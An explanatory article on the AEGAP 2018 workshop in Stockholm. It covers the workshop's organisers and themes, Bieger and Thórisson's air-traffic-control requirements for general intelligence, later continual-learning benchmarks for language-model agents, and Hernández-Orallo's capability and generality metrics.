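# AEGAP 2018: the Stockholm workshop on generality, autonomy and progress in AI

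## What was AEGAP 2018, and who brought it together?

AEGAP 2018 (short for Architectures and Evaluation for Generality, Autonomy and Progress in AI) was a one-day research workshop held in Stockholm on Sunday 15 July 2018. Its organisers wanted to bring together people who design systems meant to have general intelligence and people who work out how to measure whether a system is general. In their call for papers, AEGAP (2018), they described their subject as "our field's original grand dream", meaning autonomous agents whose intelligence matches or exceeds that of humans.

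AEGAP was part of the Federated AI Meeting, which brought several large conferences to Stockholm within the same ten days. Three of them pooled their workshops into a single programme: IJCAI-ECAI (the international and European AI conferences, combined for that year), ICML (machine learning) and AAMAS (autonomous agents). IJCAI's official list, *Workshops* (2018), has AEGAP as workshop W29, on Sunday in room C8. The conference's at-a-glance schedule, IJCAI (2018), gives the same day and room, and ICML (2018) also lists the workshop. More than two dozen other workshops ran that day. The recommended timetable for all of them left about seven hours for sessions between 8:30 and 18:00.

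Authors had until 8 May to submit 2 to 12 pages, not counting references. The organisers promised peer review and offered talks, posters or both. They also took position papers and demonstrations, and let authors resubmit work that IJCAI had rejected, as long as they attached the reviews and their replies.

### The terms in the title

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform at least roughly as wide a range of tasks as a human can. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can perform with a given level of resources. One system can be more general than another and still fall far short of AGI. Autonomy is a system's capacity to set and pursue its own subgoals and to change its behaviour without being reprogrammed. A thermostat has practically none, because its designer chose what it measures, what it aims at and how it reacts.

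A cognitive architecture is the fixed overall design of an intelligent system, covering its memory, learning, reasoning and control components and how they interact. Soar and ACT-R are long-running examples. The idea owes much to Allen Newell, a founder of AI research. *Cognitive Architectures* recounts that Newell wanted researchers to build complete models of intelligent behaviour instead of studying mental capacities one at a time. He also wanted them to test those models on the range of tasks that people handle, and to judge them by generality and flexibility instead of success in a single domain. His proposal thus covered both design and evaluation, although in practice different people took them up.

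The people who took up evaluation distinguish task-oriented evaluation, based on a system's score on particular tasks or benchmarks, from ability-oriented evaluation, based on underlying abilities that explain and predict its performance across many tasks. José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia used this contrast in the subtitle of a long review article two years before the workshop (Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*).

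Chess shows the difference between task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would get the highest possible mark in a task-oriented evaluation of chess. Nobody could predict from that mark how well it would plan a delivery route, which it could not do at all. An ability-oriented evaluator would want to measure something like planning, using many tasks of graded difficulty that might include chess, and would expect the result to carry over to planning tasks outside the test.

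In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, a workshop paper about air traffic control, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) argued that task-oriented methods are inadequate for tracking progress towards AGI, partly because researchers build systems specialised for whatever test becomes the target. They defined a cognitive ability as a property that an agent needs to perform well in information-processing tasks with corresponding properties. Psychologists have models of human cognitive abilities, with general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy of narrower abilities. Bieger and Thórisson conceded that researchers had yet to identify the equivalent abilities for machines and work out which tests measure them. This is a large concession, because an ability score depends on a theory of abilities that did not yet exist for AI, while a benchmark score is at least easy to obtain.

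### Three workshops in one slot

AEGAP describes itself as a merger of three workshops. EGPAI, on evaluating the generality of AI systems and the speed of progress in the field, was due for its third edition. AGA, on architectures for generality and autonomy, was due for its second. AAEA, on general AI architectures and the emergence of autonomy, would have been new.

The conferences had encouraged such combinations. In December 2017, Sabater-Mir (2017) circulated the call for workshop proposals, *Joint IJCAI/ECAI/AAMAS/ICML Workshops*, with a warning that limited space would make the programme unusually competitive. Joint proposals from organisers of several earlier events would have an advantage, and the conferences expected to merge overlapping proposals into one slot. No public document shows whether the AEGAP organisers joined forces before they applied or at the conferences' request.

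EGPAI, the oldest of the three, began in The Hague in August 2016 as a satellite of ECAI, under the name Evaluating General-Purpose AI. At the time, companies were releasing many software platforms on which a single program could attempt many tasks. OpenAI's Universe, released that December, offered 1,000 environments, from browser tasks to video games. *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni et al., 2017) reports that participants in The Hague asked whether the existing tasks and benchmarks could serve as a general basis for comparing AI systems, and whether there could be a theory of tasks or of cognitive abilities. They also asked how an agent's specialisation relates to how quickly it approaches optimal performance.

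By the organisers' account, the workshop's most relevant outcome was a list of things that evaluators urgently needed to understand: how tasks relate to one another, what makes a task or an environment difficult, and how much depends on the way a system receives its observations and rewards. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explained that more platforms would not settle these questions, because the platforms together held an unstructured collection of tasks, with no clear criteria for including, excluding or weighting them. Even success "in all tasks" has no meaning until someone specifies how probable each task is. One proposal gives more weight to tasks with a short description, but Hernández-Orallo preferred to weight tasks by difficulty, measured by the complexity of the simplest solution.

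The second EGPAI met in Melbourne on 20 August 2017, during that year's IJCAI. The organisers repeated the questions from The Hague in their call, EGPAI (2017), and added one about how a system's internal structure affects the difficulty of performing and learning different tasks. They planned a panel on evaluating autonomous agents and a special session on the General AI Challenge, a competition run by the company GoodAI. They announced two invited speakers, David Dowe of Monash University and Jan Feyereisl of GoodAI.

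AGA met in the same city one day earlier but is less well documented. OpenAERA's *Publications*, a reading list for a cognitive architecture named AERA, includes one AGA paper, in which Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University asked what methodology could lead to general and autonomous systems. He objected that AI researchers build systems by hand, as programmers build any other software, and so fix in advance what the system's inputs mean and what its goals are. An autonomous system would have to work out much of that for itself. Thórisson also co-organised EGPAI the next day, so architects and evaluators were already meeting before their workshops merged.

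AAEA had no earlier edition. Its title suggests an interest in how general intelligence might emerge from the interaction of simpler parts. Several topics in the AEGAP call fit this theme, including the emergence of symbolic logic from neural networks and the principles of swarm intelligence.

### The organisers

Seventeen people signed the call as organisers. It names no chair and does not sort them, but most of them fall into recognisable groups.

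| Field | Organisers |
|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI and robotics in Japan | Kenji Doya (Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology), Satoshi Kurihara (University of Electro-Communications), Itsuki Noda (National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology), Tadahiro Taniguchi (Ritsumeikan University), Hiroaki Wagatsuma (Kyushu Institute of Technology), Hiroshi Yamakawa (University of Tokyo and Dwango AI Lab) |
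| AGI architectures | Kristinn Thórisson (Reykjavik University), Pei Wang (Temple University), Claes Strannegård (Chalmers University of Technology and University of Gothenburg), Jordi Bieger (Delft University of Technology and Reykjavik University) |
| Evaluation of AI | José Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed (Technical University of Valencia), Nader Chmait (Victoria University) |
| Existential risk | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University of Cambridge) |
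| Others | Antonio Chella (University of Palermo), Lola Cañamero (University of Hertfordshire) |

These groups overlap, since Bieger wrote about evaluation as well as architectures, and Chella co-authored several papers on AERA. All five organisers of the 2017 EGPAI workshop reappear: Chmait, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Strannegård and Thórisson. Nobody recorded who brought in AAEA, though the six researchers from Japan are the most likely candidates.

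AEGAP had seventeen organisers, and researchers on architectures and robotics far outnumbered those on evaluation. Hernández-Orallo, today the best-known name on the evaluation side, was one of the seventeen. The workshop's submission page and its website, which was hosted on a Reykjavik University server, also suggest that AEGAP was not primarily his workshop.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin stand out because their centre studies existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Neither was on the EGPAI 2017 committees.

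### What the organisers asked for

The call has two lists of topics, one with 12 entries on evaluation and one with 25 on architectures. Under evaluation, the organisers asked for analyses of benchmarks and competitions, definitions of generality, and accounts of how tasks and abilities depend on each other. They also wanted better ways to characterise difficulty, including the energy, time and number of trials that a task requires. Several entries borrow from psychology, including one on computer programs that take IQ tests and one on "universal psychometrics", a theory of mental measurement that would apply equally to humans, animals and machines. The list also includes practical concerns such as chatbots, teams of agents and the reproducibility of AI research.

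The architecture list is longer and less orderly. It starts with the analysis of what autonomy and generality require, followed by design proposals, new programming languages and ways of combining logic with neural networks. Much of it concerns systems that develop. The organisers invited work on "baby machines" that learn continuously from experience, self-programming, curiosity and emotion as sources of motivation, and how to educate a system with general intelligence. Cumulative learning, in which a system learns continually from experience so that new knowledge builds on old without erasing it, appears under both headings.

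Forecasting and risk take up half of one of the 37 entries. The last item on the evaluation list starts with methods for evaluating perception, then adds "Analysis of progress scenarios, AI progress forecasting, associated risks." The 2017 EGPAI call ended with the same item on perception but without these words. They were added in 2018, the year the two Cambridge researchers joined, which suggests that those researchers contributed them. Safety has no entry of its own. The closest thing to one is a sentence in the introduction about wanting AI that understands its users and their values.

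### What survives of the day

The organisers planned to publish the accepted papers as a pre-proceedings volume on the workshop's website and were considering a special issue of a journal. Searches found neither of these, nor a programme, a list of invited speakers or an attendance figure. The public record therefore does not show who spoke, how many papers the reviewers accepted, or whether architects and evaluators had much discussion with each other.

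Apart from the call and the conference schedules, the only remaining records are a handful of papers that their authors kept online. Bieger and Thórisson printed the workshop's name and date at the top of their air traffic control paper. OpenAERA lists another paper for the same date, "Abduction, Deduction & Causal-Relational Models", by Thórisson and Arthur Talbot. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to its likely cause, and deduction here means reasoning forward from a model to its consequences. A paper on AI and the future of work was also part of the workshop.

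Two of these three come from Thórisson's group in Reykjavik, which keeps thorough publication lists, so they are a poor guide to the day's overall programme. Other work by the organisers from the same period, including their measures of generality and a paper on the neglected costs of AI progress, clearly relates to the workshop's themes, but no document shows that anyone presented it there.

### After Stockholm

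A second AEGAP was planned for IJCAI in Macao in August 2019. The call, AEGAP (2019), describes it as a "proposed" workshop, and it is unclear whether it went ahead. Its organisers wanted a general system to handle a wide variety of data, situations and tasks, and also to explain itself and deserve trust. They wanted an autonomous system to work without constant readjustment by its creators, accumulate knowledge and evaluate its own progress.

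The committee had shrunk to six. Thórisson, Yamakawa, Noda and Kurihara stayed on, and Ryutaro Ichise and Xiang Li joined. The researchers from Valencia and Cambridge had left. Forecasting and risk were no longer among the topics, but benchmarks and theories of evaluation still were.

The following year, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Ó hÉigeartaigh organised a different event, Evaluating Progress in AI, with Emilia Gómez and Giuditta De Prato of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their call, EPAI (2020), moved the analysis of progress scenarios, forecasting and risks from the end of the topic list to the top, expanded it to cover surveillance, inequality, regulation and the displacement of workers, and dropped cognitive architectures. They argued that policymakers needed accurate forecasts to prepare in time.

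The workshop was scheduled for 30 August 2020 in Santiago de Compostela, as part of ECAI, but the pandemic delayed it until 4 September. Unlike AEGAP, it left a full schedule, which is on its website, EPAI (2020). Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone spoke on warning signs of transformative progress in AI, and John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas asked how to tell when AGI was within reach of a "Manhattan Project".

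## What must a system be able to do before it counts as general?

Among the surviving AEGAP papers, the air traffic control study by Bieger and Thórisson deals most directly with what a general system needs. They began by complaining that researchers had produced dozens of definitions of intelligence and many tests for it, but none had led to a design for AGI. To pass Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine must pass for a human in a text conversation. The founders of the field, in their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, wanted machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Such goals describe a finished system but not the components an engineer would need to build.

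### From a job to a list of requirements

Software engineers usually start a project by working out what the system has to do, and Bieger and Thórisson proposed doing the same for AGI. An AGI could in principle learn anything a human can learn. Humans can direct air traffic, so an AGI must have whatever a machine needs to take over that job. Researchers can therefore identify requirements for every AGI by studying one real job, without first agreeing on what general intelligence is. Bieger and Thórisson claimed only that each requirement is necessary, and they expected a true AGI to need more.

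An evaluator can also use the list as a test, by checking for each requirement whether the system's design includes components that could meet it. This evaluation is white-box, because the evaluator looks inside the system, and offline, because nothing has to run. Most AI tests ignore the design and score what a running system does. Bieger and Thórisson saw the two approaches as complementary. Reading the design helps most when nobody has built the system yet, or when a team has to choose between candidate architectures.

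Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues had already discussed the trade-off in their 2016 paper *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. They preferred black-box tests for fair comparisons, such as those between humans and machines, but thought examining a system's internals was more useful for finding weak points. They also noted that some properties, such as the learning algorithm, are part of the design, while others, such as performance on a task, emerge only when the system interacts with the world.

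### Why air traffic control

They analysed the job of arrival control, which means keeping incoming aircraft flowing efficiently while maintaining a minimum distance between them. Isavia, the company that runs Iceland's airports, paid for part of the work.

Air traffic controllers aim to prevent every crash and have refined their working methods for about a century. They have good reason to refuse a machine that beats humans on average, because it might still fail in ways nobody can predict. A new system therefore has to start with one task, beside a human controller, and take on others gradually. Rules and directives can also change from one day to the next, so programmers who wrote separate software for each task would have to keep rewriting it. Bieger and Thórisson also considered self-driving cars and water management, but air traffic control combines the time pressure of driving with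 a human workflow that already works extremely well.

Air traffic control has remained difficult to automate. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, report that after five decades of research no system in operation makes controllers' decisions for them. Existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but controllers still decide what to do.

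### The nineteen requirements

Bieger and Thórisson identified 19 requirements in four groups. One of their examples, a change in the minimum separation between aircraft, shows what the requirements mean in practice. In basic training for British air traffic controllers, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose a directive raises the lateral minimum to 7 nautical miles, starting at midnight.

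| Requirement | What the system must do the next morning |
|---|---|
| **Ways of learning** | |
| From examples | Learn the wider spacing from traffic situations paired with correct instructions |
| Without feedback | Notice where queues now form, though nobody points them out |
| From rewards | Improve its sequencing when the only signal is a later score, such as total delay |
| From teaching | Learn from a controller who explains the rule or demonstrates it |
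| **Cumulative learning** | |
| Multitask | Apply the new minimum in every task it has learned, including conflict detection |
| Online | Learn from each aircraft as it arrives, without going over old data many times |
| Lifelong | Keep learning during the shift, without designers starting a training phase |
| Transfer | Reuse what it knows about speeds and descents, and drop the belief that 5 miles is enough |
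| Few-shot | Get the rule right after hearing it once or seeing a few cases |
| **Flexibility** | |
| Modular | Let the controller switch off one function, such as sequencing, and keep the rest |
| Aware of its limits | Alert the controller when it has low confidence in a decision |
| Robust to change | Cope with side effects that nobody announced, and at worst get worse gradually |
| Adaptable | Accept the new number and apply it almost at once |
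| Natural growth | Take on a further task through teaching alone |
| Handling of time | Plan early enough to slow each aircraft, and interrupt the plan for anything urgent |
| Variable input and output | Handle however many aircraft are in range |
| **Understandability** | |
| Legible | Hold the rule in a form that people can read |
| Traceable | Show what led it to slow a particular flight |
| Verifiable | Keep each function small enough for a program to check |

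Adaptability differs from robustness, which concerns changes nobody expects. In a test of adaptability, the operators know about the change and can tell the system. The most adaptable system needs only to be given the new number, a less adaptable one has to retrain a single module, and one that must retrain from scratch is not adaptable at all.

Cumulative learning combines five of the abilities. A system has to retain old knowledge as it learns, but revise that knowledge when evidence contradicts it. It would fail if it learned the 7-mile rule but forgot how to manage descents, or if it protected its old knowledge so well that it kept using 5 miles. Trustworthiness has no row of its own because Bieger and Thórisson thought no single indicator could capture it. They expected it to come from many of the requirements together.

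### How existing approaches rated

Bieger and Thórisson chose a representative system for each of eight approaches. They gave each system full marks for a requirement it met with little or no change, and a partial mark for one that a variant might meet after some work.

Deep neural networks, already the most popular approach in 2018, met few of the requirements. They learned well from examples, but they needed many passes over large data sets and forgot one task when they learned the next, and people could not read how they reached their decisions. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could learn online but produced a monolithic policy that people could not interpret. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a task into reusable subtasks, but designers usually have to specify the split.

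Approaches that learn readable rules or programs were easier to understand. Decision trees, for example, are easy to follow, but what they learn in one branch transfers little to another. Inductive programming, which infers a program from data, can handle a varying number of aircraft, but a human has to write much of the program first.

Only two systems met nearly the whole list, and their designers built both with AGI in mind. Pei Wang, another AEGAP organiser, developed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It reasons on the assumption that its knowledge and resources will always be insufficient, so it treats every belief as open to revision. Thórisson helped to create AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. It starts from a small "seed" of code, builds many small models of how observable things affect each other, and chains them together to predict and act. *Bounded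 Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) reports that a prototype learned to hold a real-time dialogue with humans by observing one.

Only NARS and AERA earned any marks for lifelong learning, robustness to change, natural growth and handling of time. They fell short of full marks only on traceability. NARS lost marks there because its chains of reasoning can grow too long for a person to follow.

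These marks look generous. Bieger and Thórisson estimated that a graduate student would need about a year, with extensive expert help, to produce a version of NARS that worked for their project, which is hard to reconcile with "minimal changes". They described AERA as complex, difficult to use and much less well documented than NARS.

### Does the argument hold?

The list includes what a machine needs to be trusted in a control room as well as what it needs to do the job. Human controllers do the job, although nobody can read their skills as program code, switch off a single skill or verify it automatically. If people count as generally intelligent, then legibility, modularity and verifiability are not necessary for general intelligence.

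Bieger and Thórisson offer a partial reply. People earn trust by other means, including certification, regular re-evaluation and colleagues who notice odd behaviour, and no AI system had yet reached the point of undergoing such checks, except perhaps measurements of response time. This is a good reason to want machines with readable designs, but it does not make readability part of generality. The requirements for cumulative learning are better justified, because people do learn that way.

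Bieger and Thórisson based the ratings on their own judgement, and they reported no second rater and no experiment. One of them had helped to build AERA, a system they rated. AERA's designers, Nivel and colleagues, had published their own requirements in 2013. They wanted a system that works for long periods without its designers, learns continually and in real time, and models itself. These aims are close to several items on the 2018 list. Bieger and Thórisson said that most earlier lists came from researchers' intuitions and that theirs came from analysing a domain, but the overlap makes it hard to tell how much the domain contributed.

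The two top scores also do not show that the list helps anyone design a system. AERA was at least five years old by then, and NARS was older. A new architecture built from the list and tested on a real task would be better evidence. Some items on the list also cannot be judged from a design alone. Robustness to change, for instance, emerges in use, according to a distinction that Bieger and colleagues drew in 2016. Bieger and Thórisson described NARS as robust without reporting any test of its robustness.

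Researchers have since begun to give AI systems the kind of assessment that human controllers take. Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, for machines. Instructors watched each system handle three half-hour simulations, and a certified assessor graded it on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Neither system was a cumulative learner. Falcon, which searches for optimal flight paths, passed only coordination in January 2025. Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, passed none of the four categories in January and all but safety in August.

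Hawk failed on safety in both rounds. In one summary, the assessor wrote that it had kept aircraft separated throughout, but noted one unsafe clearance and six occasions on which it had not ensured separation, meaning that its instructions would not have kept aircraft apart if something had gone wrong. Keeping aircraft separated was not enough for the assessors, much as Bieger and Thórisson had said of the profession. But Hawk's progress shows how far a system can get on the basics without learning. Its developers read the assessors' comments and rewrote its logic by hand. Bieger and Thórisson wanted to avoid that kind of work, and it would be hard to repeat for every new directive.

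### From a checklist to dimensions

In 2019 the builders of NARS and AERA jointly published *Cumulative Learning*, a fuller account of the second group of requirements. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues objected that researchers were studying lifelong learning, transfer learning and multitask learning in isolation. They doubted that anyone could later combine the resulting mechanisms into one coherent system, because the mechanisms rest on incompatible theories.

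They defined cumulative learning as the continual integration of new information, from many contexts, into a single body of knowledge. In the central process, unification, the learner compares each new piece of information with what it already knows, then generalises, corrects or replaces old knowledge as needed. It does this even when no task requires it.

The paper gives the number of dimensions along which learners differ as 14, but it lists 15. Six concern memory, including what the learner stores, what it can recall when a problem requires it, and what it forgets. Four concern timing, including how many things it can learn at once and how often it integrates new information. The other five concern generality, including the range of data it accepts and whether it gets better at learning. A system can fall anywhere between two extremes on each dimension, so the scheme allows finer distinctions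 than the 2018 marks.

Two points go beyond the earlier paper. The first is that a good learner has to forget, because memory and computing time are finite. NARS lowers the priority of some knowledge and deletes some of it. AERA also saves space by replacing specific values with variables that cover a range. The second is that real life does not come divided into tasks, yet many methods for lifelong learning need someone to announce when a new task begins. Thórisson and colleagues asked whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal, or from playing squash.

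They gave no scales for measuring the dimensions and admitted that the dimensions overlap, which they attributed to the lack of a proper theory of learning. They claimed only that NARS and AERA had taken some important steps.

### Language-model agents on the same list

Neural networks have changed a great deal since Bieger and Thórisson rated them. Few-shot learning, which they ruled out for neural networks in 2018, has been routine since 2020, because a large language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Today's agents combine such a model with a "harness", the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent can save notes and skills as it works and use them later, so it meets, at least in form, Bieger and Thórisson's minimum for lifelong learning, which was that learning should continue without designers stepping in.

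*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such agents learn by running each system twice on the same series of problems, once with access to its earlier experience and once without. The gain is the improvement in score divided by the largest improvement possible. If a system scores 0.4 without experience and 0.5 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.1 out of 0.6, or about 17%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of its work in its prompt, gained 25.4% and beat every system with a dedicated memory. The models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

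One of their tests closely resembles the overnight rule change. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, and halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept using early mistaken assumptions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. But nobody tells the agent about the migration, so this tests robustness rather than adaptability. Adaptability should be easier for a language model, since an operator can type in the new rule.

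Newer models still struggle with long sequences of related work. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents attempted 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each level. The marking is strict, since a submission must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and an agent that fails one level forfeits the rest of that task. The scores also mix learning with general competence. The researchers acknowledge that separating the two would require comparison runs in which the agent's memory is reset before each task.

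Agents still forget when they store what they learn in external memory instead of in model weights. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LifeMem* that agents with memory lose earlier abilities as experience accumulates, and they reduced the problem by grouping similar past work into reusable skills. *PATH-Bench* (2026) shows that an agent can transfer knowledge well to new tasks and still fail to retain it. By the 2019 definition, these agents also lack unification, because nothing merges their notes with the knowledge in the model's weights.

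There is less evidence that current systems are aware of their limits. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, surveyed the literature and concluded that these systems have limited ability to recognise uncertainty or notice their own failures. Some agents do have the kind of mechanism Bieger and Thórisson wanted. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, cite KnowNo, which asks for help when it is uncertain. They found no system that also uses its uncertainty to decide how much effort to spend, when to interrupt its work and when to stop.

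Language models differ most from the networks of 2018 in having reasoning that people can inspect, because they write out intermediate steps in words. A controller could read these steps and the agent's saved notes, but this meets the traceability requirement only if the written steps actually produced the decision. The advantage may not last. Akinrele and colleagues regard the dependence on written reasoning as a weakness and describe newer methods that move reasoning into the model's hidden states, where people cannot read it.

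In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller on a single sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, using the pilot's real transmissions. Six of the models were fairly small open ones and only one flight was tested, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems. The models reproduced the style of controllers' speech much better than its content. Adding more rules to the prompt did not help, and the most heavily scripted prompt did worst as errors built up, which suggests that a model given the rules will not necessarily apply them. In one run, a model had fallen into a loop of acknowledgements and answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and sent the pilot to the next controller. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with those of the real controller, it gave the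 correct handoff and radio frequency.

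## How can the generality of an AI system be measured?

An evaluator can use a list like Bieger and Thórisson's to see what a design lacks, but not to calculate how general the finished system is. José Hernández-Orallo, another AEGAP organiser, was working on a numerical measure of generality in the same months. He set out his definitions in *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) on 15 March, four months before the workshop, as notes for his archive and colleagues. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also helped to organise AEGAP, later worked on the measure with him. No document shows that any of them presented this work in Stockholm.

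### Why an average score is not enough

Two systems can get the same high average score on a test, one by handling all the easy tasks and the other by mastering a number of hard tasks while failing some easy ones. Most people would call only the first system general.

An evaluator could measure generality by how much a system's scores vary across tasks. In his notes, Hernández-Orallo compared two agents on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, and the other gets four perfect scores and a zero. Both average 0.8, but the first has a lower variance (0.002 against 0.16), so it looks more general. This reasoning works only if the five tasks are equally difficult. If the zero came on a task much harder than the rest, the second agent may have reached its limit, as any system with finite resources eventually does.

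Hernández-Orallo therefore defined generality as success on a wide range of tasks up to some level of difficulty. In *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2020) gave the example of a pocket calculator, which people consider general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers with too many digits. They would not consider it general if it could multiply only even numbers.

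The definition also avoids a theoretical obstacle. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, which seems to rule out general intelligence. The theorems assume, roughly, that every problem is equally likely. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo replied that this assumption fails if very difficult problems are less likely than easy ones, and that an agent can then do well in general by solving problems up to a certain difficulty.

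### Capability and generality

The formulas below come from Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. An evaluator first gives every task a difficulty, h, and then plots the agent's average success at each difficulty, ψ(h), on a scale from 0 to 1. This plot is the agent characteristic curve. Capability, Ψ, is the area under it:

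Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a single downward step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it. To measure this, the evaluator calculates a second quantity, M, in which each success counts in proportion to its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. For a perfect step, M equals Ψ²/2. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes further to the right, which makes M larger. The spread, S, measures this excess, and generality, Γ, is its reciprocal:

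S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 / S

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, take a test whose tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. B solves half the tasks at every difficulty. C fails every task up to difficulty 5 and solves every task above it. All three score 50%.

| | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
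| Agent A | 5 | 12.5 | √(25 − 25) = 0 | infinite |
| Agent B | 5 | 25 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 |
| Agent C | 5 | 37.5 | √(75 − 25) ≈ 7.07 | 0.14 |

Anyone who knows how difficult a task is can predict with certainty whether A will solve it. If two agents are both like A, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. B is harder to interpret, because its generality would be 0.2 whether it succeeded at random or had mastered half of the subject matter and knew nothing about the rest.

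Γ depends on the units of difficulty, so it can't be compared across tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore added a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1. It compares an agent's squared spread with those of two imaginary agents of the same capability, one like B and one like C. The printed formula mistakenly takes the square root of a number that is negative for every agent more general than B. Without the root, A, B and C get +1, 0 and −1, which matches the accompanying text.

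### What the measure found in video games

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied an earlier formula to two collections of games. For the first, they gathered published results of about 40 learning algorithms on 49 Atari games. The second came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played 49 games they had not seen before. Each game had five levels and each program tried every level five times, for a total of 28,175 trials.

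The games had no ready-made measure of difficulty, so the researchers estimated one with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It infers the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers from the same table of results. They calculated an agent's generality by adding up the variance of its results at each difficulty and taking the reciprocal.

In an analysis of game-playing programs, researchers found that an agent can have uneven scores and still be general. AIJim, a competition program that searches through possible sequences of moves, had widely varying scores but was consistent on games of similar difficulty. NovTea, which used more specific tuning, had more even scores but lower generality.

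The analysis also found games that make poor test items. Tennis came out as the most difficult Atari game, yet the weaker algorithms did slightly better on it than the stronger ones, probably because a player can avoid heavy losses by never serving. Of the 41 Atari games that the researchers could analyse, three others had the same problem.

The earlier formula is also flawed because it would count Agent C as perfectly general. Agent C fails every easy task and solves every hard one, so its results have no variance at any difficulty level. The 2021 formula gives it the worst possible score.

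### People, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues went on to apply the 2021 measure to a wide range of existing data. These are most of their results, with generality in its normalised form:

| Test | Subjects | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | 1,472 people, 5 macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
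| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, by similarity to other flowers | 419 classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, by depth of decision tree | 419 classifiers | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari games, by rank | 23 AI systems, human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| General Video Game AI | 23 programs | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical cognition | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

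The letter series show most clearly what the measure adds. Subjects had to continue a sequence of letters or fill a gap in one, and the researchers calculated each item's difficulty in advance from the complexity of its pattern. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the humans. They solved some hard series based on such progressions but failed simple ones with other kinds of pattern.

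In the maze test, participants had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. About 13% of them did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones, perhaps because they used a strategy that suited only some layouts. The rats had to pick out a new odour from those they had already smelled, with up to 72 to remember. Most of the rats succeeded about as often with many odours as with few, although researchers often assume that an animal copes until its memory is full and then fails.

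Humans ranked first for both capability and generality in object recognition, followed by the network GoogLeNet v3. The correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks because the test covered a narrow range of difficulties and each of the eight data points pooled the results of a whole group or network.

The high averages in the last four rows also deserve caution, because the researchers derived difficulty from how the subjects, or a reference group, had performed. If a task counts as easy because most subjects did well on it, the subjects will appear to do better on easy tasks.

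### One agent or a whole population

Psychologists usually study general intelligence through the g factor. Charles Spearman noticed over a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the statistical factor that accounts for this shared variation. It describes a population taking a particular set of tests. Psychologists can estimate a g score for one person, but they cannot tell from a high score whether that person did well throughout or failed consistently at one kind of problem.

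The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same data. In the maze results, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, so there was no dominant general factor, but some individuals had very high generality.

Measuring an AI system against a population of other systems is a particular problem because anyone can change the population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues pointed out that if someone adds many copies of one specialised program to a data set, the other programs start to look unusual. Each agent's measured capability and generality stay the same if task difficulty is derived from the tasks themselves.

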